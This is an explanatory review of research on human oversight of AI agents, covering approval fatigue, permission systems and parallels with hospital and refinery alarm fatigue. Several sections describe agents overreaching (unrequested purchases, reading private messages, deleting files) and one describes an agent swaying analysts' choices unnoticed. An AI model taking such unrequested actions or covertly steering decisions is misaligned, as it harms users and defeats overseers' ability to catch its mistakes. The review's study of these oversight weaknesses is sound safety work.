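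In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, each person worked both with and without timers, and people did not accept significantly more bad advice when timed. One likely reason is that people who had worked with timers kept working faster after the timers were gone. If reviewers at work do the same, a busy period could affect their reviews after it ends, although this experiment involved only 20 minutes of puzzles.

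In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked about 300 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Each person judged some reviews under a time limit, earning a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. The AI's advice was wrong on half of the reviews, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was.

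Under time pressure, people more often gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. The effect was clearest in a group that also saw a written explanation from a language model. That group also became less likely to accept correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. Time pressure therefore seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, a loss of sensitivity in signal detection terms. If they had only become more trusting of the AI, they would have accepted more of its correct advice too.

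They also hurried more than they needed to, taking about 20 of the 30 seconds on average. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." When a wrong answer cost them money, people instead spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* also varied time pressure in one of its three experiments. Together, the experiments involved more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Accurate AI advice offset some of the harm that time pressure did to people's reasoning. Faulty advice made people less accurate whether or not they were short of time. People also became more confident when they used the AI, even after it had led them into mistakes.

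### Why the experiments disagree

Older research on luggage screening produced conflicting results even on whether time pressure raises reliance. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) tested 45 novices who had either 5 or 10 seconds to search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. For half of the images, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time marked the bag as safe or dangerous. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90% to 84% but did not make people rely more on the aid. They were also more inclined to call a bag safe under the shorter limit, though this may partly reflect the experiment's rules, which counted a bag as safe if nobody judged it in time.

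Several earlier studies by Rice and colleagues found that extreme time pressure made people follow an automated aid more closely. Rieger and colleagues suggest that those studies set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The aid in their own study was also only moderately reliable, and the task was not very difficult. Participants were slightly more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to rely on it when time was short.

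Results from other work by Rieger and Manzey are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one of the pair's studies as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search task in which hurried people with an aid examined less of each X-ray, a sign that they relied on the aid more.

| Experiment | People without advice | Machine's advice | Reliance under time pressure | Acceptance of bad advice under time pressure |
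|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 63–68% correct | 92% correct | Higher | No significant change |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Wrong by 14–15 points on average | Highly accurate on about half of the images | Higher | No more frequent |
| Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups | Scores of 51–66% | Score of 70% | Measured only for bad advice | Higher |
| Haduong and Smith | Little better than chance | 50% correct | Mixed | Higher, most clearly with written explanations |
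| Rieger and colleagues | 88% correct | 85% correct | No change | Not measured separately |

The results differ partly because people needed the advice more in some experiments than in others. In the face-matching experiment the machine was far more accurate than the people, whereas in luggage screening it was slightly less accurate. Even without a time limit, participants in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* asked for automated help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. A time limit makes a task harder, so it could increase reliance in the same way.

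The effect of time pressure also depends on when it is applied. Hua and colleagues limited how long people could look before giving a first answer, but not how long they could consider the advice afterward. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues that varied the two periods separately. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance, but giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it, presumably because changing an answer takes more effort than keeping it. A person who approves an agent's request usually has no earlier answer to keep, so the quickest response is to accept the proposal.

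A third factor is how much work checking takes. In the alien puzzle, people could easily confirm that a recommended medicine was valid, but to find out whether a better one existed, they had to work through the rest of the rules. Under time pressure, they may have done only the first check. A programmer can likewise see at a glance that a command deletes branches, but needs longer to find out whose work is on them.

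Most of these experiments found that people relied more on the machine under time pressure. The main exceptions are cases where people had little to gain from the advice or little time to reconsider after seeing it. The evidence that people also accept more of the machine's mistakes is weaker and comes mainly from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. The face-matching and pathology experiments included too few relevant cases to rule out this effect.

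### When relying more makes sense

Time pressure makes people less accurate, but it need not affect the machine. It can therefore be rational to rely on the machine more. Suppose a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question and disagree. If the person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the machine is the one that is right is

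*a*(1 − *h*)/(*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*))

Given the accuracies in the face-matching experiment, the machine would be right in about 85% of disagreements after a 10-second look and 88% after a 2-second look. People should therefore usually switch to the machine's answer in both cases, with slightly more reason to do so after the shorter look. In the luggage experiment, the aid would be right in about 39% of disagreements when people had 10 seconds and 52% when they had 5, so they should trust their own judgement when they have 10 seconds, but it hardly matters which answer they choose when they have 5. These figures are rough because cases that are hard for people may also be hard for machines, and because the luggage accuracies include bags that people judged with the aid.

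In the alien puzzles, advice helped people under time pressure. Without advice, they scored 66% untimed and 51% timed. When they saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, they scored 77% untimed and 74% timed. With timers, they accepted more bad recommendations, but the good ones made up for most of the accuracy they would otherwise have lost.

This reasoning treats every mistake as equally serious, but an approval step is meant to catch the machine's mistakes. Someone who copied the facial recognition system on every pair would have been right 92.3% of the time, well above the average participant, but would have caught none of the system's mistakes.

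## Experiments in which people approve the actions of AI agents

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people had to allow or refuse an action, whereas participants in the experiments on machine advice answered a question and could then change their answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Each saw one planted dangerous command among Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

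The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also tested the same commands in auto mode, where a classifier, an AI model that reviews each action, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
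|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone and 76 points more than the testers alone.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed instead of 6, and added 1.5 points. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise.

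Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked during the experiment. A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. The classifier can't be that strict, because people use it for daily work, but part of its lead over the testers could come from being stricter than they were.

### Would programmers at work do better?

Some features of the experiment probably lowered the testers' catch rate. The code was not theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A tester who noticed the command might reasonably have decided it was harmless because the environment existed only for the study. Reid and colleagues recommend running seeded tests under the load that reviewers face in deployment, which a study environment only partly reproduces.

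The testers also lacked what a project's owner would know, such as whose work is on a branch. The gain of 0.6 points is therefore an estimate for reviewers who know little about the project beyond what is on the screen, and the gain might be larger if the owner did the reviewing.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the effect of this is harder to judge. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would have raised the catch rate. But Anthropic did not tell the testers which behaviour it was measuring, so they may have put the extra care into their coding. They may also have assumed that the organisers would not let them do any real damage.

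Showing each tester only one bad command does not bias the average catch rate, and with so many testers the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. However, with only one bad command per tester, the result could mean either that one tester in seven reads every prompt or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer could deal with the first problem by choosing reviewers carefully, but not with the second. Dangerous commands were rare in the test, which probably lowered the catch rate, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. They are also rare in ordinary use, so their rarity makes the test more realistic.

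Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans. That commercial interest would not have made the testers less attentive. But Anthropic chose the commands, and it may have chosen the kind it built the classifier to block. That would raise the classifier's figure more than it lowered the testers'. The developer Simon Willison, on his blog the day after the announcement, accepted that constant prompts make people careless. He also noted that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through planted instructions.

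These weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Even if programmers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

### Fatigue or different testers?

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate is below the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer. If the rate had stayed at 17% throughout, testers would still have missed about 83% of the commands, so fatigue during the session can explain only a small part of the misses.

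It is also unclear whether fatigue caused the drop. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the experimenters placed the command at random and few testers left before reaching it, the two groups should be alike, and the session itself would have caused the drop. Anthropic does not say how it chose the position. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would tend to be the fastest to click through them, and they might have missed it at the start too. The late commands were probably no harder to recognise, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Showing each tester one dangerous command early and another late would help settle this, although a tester who caught the first might then watch for the second.

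Even if each person's catch rate did fall, tiredness may not be the cause. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by AI agents, considers three reasons why approvals might rise over time: reviewers learn to trust the agent, their backlog grows, or they stop looking closely out of habit. Reviewers approved more while writing 28% fewer comments. This fits habit better than trust, because reviewers who only trusted the agent more could have approved more without inspecting less. But some of the reduction in effort may have been rational.

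Data on harmless prompts would help here too. Suppose the testers at first refused 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. If the testers then became more lenient but could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones equally well, their refusals of harmless prompts would have fallen to about 0.5% as their catch rate fell from 17% to 5%. If those refusals had stayed at 3%, the testers would have become worse at telling the two apart.

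### Three permission systems for everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

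One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask first, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories, so the assistant took them without asking.

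| Permission system | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| Model chooses what to ask | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the system in which a model chose what to ask, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed most necessary actions under all three systems. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time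 spent setting the rules.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to automatic action. The rules therefore settled few decisions in advance, and participants were still asked to approve most overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically.

Choosing "ask" made sense for some categories, since a ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But no task required access to private information, so banning it would have blocked all of that overreach without interfering with any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that ban, though they could not know in advance what the assistant would try to do.

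Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting for that group alone. This does not seem to have produced the result, because the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants Yan had assigned at random.

### Why fewer prompts did not mean closer scrutiny

Turan's argument for fewer approval prompts depends on reviewers getting tired. Participants finished Yan's whole study in about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may not have tired any of them. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10.9 could therefore save little attention, and the study does not test what happens after hundreds of prompts.

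Which prompts remain also matters, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in simulations with an assumed rate of fatigue. Yan's second group saw a nearly ideal selection, with seven of ten prompts concerning overreach, but still blocked no more overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts. An automatic filter used at work may choose less well. Yan cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode by Ji and colleagues, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority. The researchers had deliberately made the prompts in that test ambiguous.

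Participants seem to have struggled more with judgement than with attention, because some of the overreach looked helpful. Among people who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Someone who would be glad of the phone call is not careless to approve it, so some of the overreach that participants approved was help they were happy to accept.

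But people also approved actions that they had said they did not want. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle similar situations. In the group with standing rules, participants were later asked 56 times to approve an overreach action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it 24 times. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details.

None of this explains why people with standing rules approved more overreach than the others. One possible reason is that participants who banned a category never saw its prompts, so the more permissive participants answered them. That could raise the approval rate at the prompts, but Yan's total for blocked overreach includes everything the bans stopped, and it was still only 40%. Even if participants had refused all 15 actions that ran automatically, the total would have been 46%, well below the 60% for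 people asked to approve every action.

People who have set rules may feel that the system already protects them, and so become less careful when it requests approval. Or people who see every routine action may get a clearer idea of what the task requires. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the systems, which gives the first explanation little support, but the study was not designed to test either explanation.

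People who approved every action in Yan's study caught overreach more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, even though some of the overreach was fairly innocuous. Overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session. Yan's participants also had no other work to do, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. Other researchers are testing screens that give more context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers use screens that showed different amounts of information about an action's cumulative consequences.

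### Mistakes in finished work

People also miss mistakes when they review work that an agent has finished. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* each used a coding agent for six programming tasks. Two of the tasks each contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and the researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, or 39%.

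Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three solutions. Practice may account for some of that improvement.

In interviews before the experiment, people said a visible failure "snapped" them back into checking, but the effect may not last long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Still, an approver who relaxed after a single uneventful task would seldom be alert when a rare dangerous request arrived.

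A plausible sequence of steps can also hide a mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had produced. The employees recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers, depending on how the screen displayed the agent's work. The questions differed between displays, so the results do not show which display was best. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In an earlier round, 12 people had the agent compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them then found the correct answer.

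Detection rates were lower still when an attacker had tampered with the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, and afterwards asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% had, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder on the screen and 25% of those interrupted by an alert. The exact differences between warnings are uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The figures also include people who answered "unsure", and noticing a problem is easier than acting on it, so they probably overstate how many attacks the participants would have stopped.

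An agent can also influence decisions that contain no mistake for a reviewer to catch. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. At four points the analysts had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A later reviewer usually could not have told from those justifications that the agent had shaped the decision.

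## Alarm fatigue in hospitals and industrial control rooms

Yan's participants supervised an assistant for about 11 minutes, and Anthropic's testers each worked through one coding session. Nurses and control-room operators, by contrast, deal with alarms on every shift for years. Studies and accident investigations of how they respond form the longest record of people dealing with too many machine signals at work.

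### Why people stop responding

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. One explanation is that after enough false alarms, people expect the next one to be false too. Another is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real.

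Suppose one alarm in ten is real and a nurse can't tell which. A nurse who matches that rate by responding to 10% of the alarms will miss 90% of the real ones. The nurse should respond every time if missing a real alarm is more than ten times as bad as making a trip to the bedside, and never if it is less than ten times as bad. Matching is worse than the better of these two rules. In practice, nurses know things about their patients that the monitor doesn't measure, so they can often do better than any fixed rule.

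People may also have more alarms than they can handle. A nurse who trusts every alarm still can't be in two rooms at once. Extra staff would relieve that overload but wouldn't make the monitor more trustworthy.

False alarms are hard to avoid when emergencies are rare. Let *p* be the share of a monitor's readings that come from an emergency, *H* the share of those that set off an alarm, and *F* the share of all other readings that do. Then

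share of alarms that are real = *pH*/(*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

If one reading in 10,000 comes from an emergency, and a monitor detects 99% of emergencies but also sounds on 1% of harmless readings, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Halving the false alarms raises that share to only about 2%. The same arithmetic applies to software that flags an AI agent's commands for approval.

### Alarms at the bedside

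*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days. Most of the 2.6 million alarms were silent, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

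Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Many of the correct ones needed no treatment either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The hospital had also added to the noise by changing the monitors' alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from the default silent message to a beep. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation were among those who set off excessive numbers of alarms.

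*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020) cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital, and 771 in one of its intensive care units. It also describes a week in a children's intensive care unit when about 5% of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) says that less than 23% of intensive care alarms call for action. These shares differ partly because some researchers count every correct alarm, while others leave out those for brief, harmless episodes as useless.

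### Nurses on camera

To study how nurses respond to alarms, Bonafide and colleagues used up to six cameras per room to film 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital, for a total of 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come in or look through a door or window. They also judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward.

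Nurses took longer to respond when the same patient's monitors had recently produced many alarms that needed no action.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward | Time by which nurses had responded to 75% of alarms, ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
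| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

On the ward, the slowdown came mostly from alarms that nurses left unanswered for a very long time. The median response after 80 or more alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But a quarter of the alarms in the noisiest group went unanswered for almost an hour. Nurses may have been dismissing some alarms altogether rather than responding more slowly to all of them.

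The study was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may also be busier, so overload could produce the same pattern as distrust of the alarms.

A larger study by the same group, covering 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video, did adjust for such differences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time the number of recent nonactionable alarms had no effect on response time. Workload did seem to matter, as nurses took 3.5 minutes to respond when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They also responded sooner to patients who had already had an alarm that needed intervention. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a life-threatening heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to other alarms.

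*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms studied were actionable. Nurses responded to those 50 in less than a minute on average, which it attributes to their skill at predicting which alarms would be important. The typical response time, like an approval rate, is therefore a poor guide to how often people miss something serious. However, 50 alarms is a small number, and part of the difference in response times may come from how "actionable" is defined. A problem that a nurse could have treated right away may pass if the nurse arrives ten minutes later, and the alarm may then not count as actionable.

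The researchers think nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to mean real danger. These rules depend on knowing the patient. A programmer who has followed an agent's work might judge its requests in a similar way, but Anthropic's testers had little knowledge of that kind.

The larger study doesn't rule out alarm fatigue, because its negative result concerns only alarms in the previous two hours. If every nurse on a unit has adapted to the noise over months or years, comparing a noisy afternoon with a quiet one won't reveal that adaptation. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8, which would fit a long-term effect. But experienced nurses may also respond more slowly because they are better at recognising harmless alarms.

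### Overriding prescribing alerts

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In the 2017 study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City accepted fewer than 1% of 326,203 drug alerts and about a fifth of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

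Ancker and colleagues used these records to distinguish between two possible causes. If clinicians had too much to process, they would accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. If they were growing used to the alerts, they would accept a new one often at first and then less often.

The number of patients and visits made no difference to whether clinicians accepted reminders. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, but in another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell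 from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If the extra reminders cause the drop, adding more eventually becomes self-defeating. With *n* reminders per visit, the number that clinicians accept is proportional to

*n* × 0.7^(*n* − 1)

Two reminders would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, three to 1.47 times as many, and four to only 1.37 times as many. Clinicians in the study typically received 3.2 reminders per visit, already close to the number that would produce the most acceptances. Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer also produced an optimum, but it relied on an assumed fatigue curve.

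The cause could also run in the other direction. If dismissed reminders return at the next visit, clinicians who accept few reminders will receive more of them, and more of those will be repeats. Ancker and colleagues could not rule this out because they compared clinicians without changing how many reminders anyone received.

A high override rate, like a high approval rate, doesn't show that people are careless. Ancker and colleagues say overrides are often justified. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. But overriding an important alert can cause serious harm. The researchers could not feasibly review more than a million alerts by hand to judge how many overrides were appropriate, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative.

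Alert quality may not be the whole explanation either. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, although both groups used the same software.

The timing of an alert also affects whether clinicians pay attention to it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, when they had something else in mind. One participant reported no fatigue, explaining that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". A hospital that measured fatigue by counting complaints would have missed this lack of reliance.

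### An alarm left off

In January 2010, a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Staff had accidentally left an alarm switched off on the patient's monitor, which delayed the response, according to WBUR's *A Death Spurs Action At MGH* (2010). As the patient's heart rate fell over 20 minutes, the central nurses' station still beeped and messages scrolled across three hallway signs. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reports that ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

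The hospital responded by disabling the off switch for the alarms on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. This stopped staff from turning off an alarm by mistake but did not reduce the number of beeps nurses heard.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a research review, describes cases where people disabled or avoided alarms from patients' wearable monitors because nurses had previously been unable to sustain the workload. Of 48 studies that examined alerts from these devices, 30 found mainly negative effects.

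### Alarm floods in refineries

Industrial alarms tend to come in bursts because a single fault can push many measurements past their limits at once. Operators therefore get the most alarms when they have the least time to respond. This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, before an explosion and fires in July 1994. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the operators' screens gave them no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective.

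EEMUA, an association of companies that own and operate industrial plants, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published a standard for them, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The engineering company ABB summarises the EEMUA limits as less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. Engineers call more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) uses a definition in which the flood ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes.

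Alarms far exceeded these limits before a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire.

| | Alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA limit in steady operation | Fewer than 1 |
| EEMUA limit just after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| "Hard to cope with" after an upset, according to EEMUA | 20–100 |
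| "Definitely excessive", according to EEMUA | More than 100 |
| Toledo, nearly 12 hours before the fire | About 52 on average |
| Toledo, last 75 minutes | 102 on average |

During the upset, naphtha, a flammable liquid, filled a tower and overflowed into a drum that normally held gas. While the tower was filling, an operator "shelved" its two high-level alarms, which temporarily hid them from the screen of active alarms. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes warned of high flow into the drum, and it went off 22 times in one minute at 6:30 p.m. It might have helped the operators work out where the liquid was coming from, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Workers released naphtha from the drum onto the ground, where the vapour caught fire and killed two of them. The valve feeding naphtha into the system stayed open for nearly 20 minutes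 after that.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the deaths by overloading the operators. It also concluded that the operators could have managed the alarms better if the refinery had made more use of two standard techniques: a short delay before an alarm sounds, and a deadband, which stops an alarm from going off repeatedly while a measurement hovers around its limit.

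These techniques would have helped only partly. The 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes came from 203 different sources. If each had sounded just once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every 10 minutes, well above the threshold for a flood. To reduce alarms further, the refinery would have needed to suppress those that were irrelevant during an upset, or to prevent the upset.

The refinery had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022. The standard recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of the time in alarm flood, averaged over at least 30 days. But 1% of 30 days is 7.2 hours, and all of it can fall within one operator's shift. In 2024, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets for individual floods. The Board reports that the refinery has since adopted EEMUA's guidance on alarm rates after an upset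 and now reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to "click something" every 10 seconds. Taken literally, that rate would give a programmer 60 requests in 10 minutes, six times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Approving a request may take less thought than responding to a refinery alarm, where the operator has to work out what is wrong, but a rate that high leaves little time for either.

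### Reducing the number of alarms

Hospitals have cut alarm counts substantially. Johns Hopkins reduced alarms on one unit from 300 to 100 per patient per day, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. A nurse there with three patients would still have had 300 alarms a day, and a staff member who worked on the project said the hospital had not yet solved the problem. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) describes a programme at Boston Medical Center that retrained staff and recalibrated equipment. The programme sharply reduced unimportant alarms, lowered noise and made patients and nurses more satisfied.

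These reports show improvements in alarm counts, noise and satisfaction, which do not establish that fewer patients came to harm. A hospital can reduce alarms by widening the limits that trigger them or making the monitors wait longer before sounding, but either change can delay a real warning. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced those alarms, but staff would also have heard about every lasting problem 30 seconds later.

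Short alarms can be useful. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that about two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in another newborn unit stopped without anyone silencing them. The stored data could not show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen. Filtering out all such alarms might therefore remove some that bring a nurse to the bedside.

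Software developers are now trying to filter alerts with machine learning. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes systems that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts and then suppress some alerts. Studies at single hospitals have shown that this is feasible, which is much weaker than showing that it makes patients safer.

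A filter that learns from doctors' responses can also learn their mistakes. If a doctor routinely overrides an important warning along with many useless ones, the filter may stop showing that warning too. The override rate would then fall, and the system would appear to have improved. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* instead labels alarms by whether they called for action. These labels are better for training a filter, provided the labellers judge what the patient needed and not just what staff did.

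### How far this applies to approvals

An ignored alarm can leave a patient without help, but an ignored approval request only leaves the AI agent idle. Fatigue alone would therefore delay approvals without making them unsafe. The danger arises because reviewers also want the blocked work to continue, so they are probably more tempted to approve requests than the alarm records suggest.

Prescribing alerts are a closer comparison, because a doctor who overrides one lets an action go ahead. But the doctor chose that action and is overriding a warning about it, whereas a coding agent proposes the action and the person is supposed to object if the action is wrong. Doctors who override alerts may be too confident in their own judgement. More persuasive warnings could help with that, but might do little for programmers who approve everything, who may be too confident in the agent's judgement.

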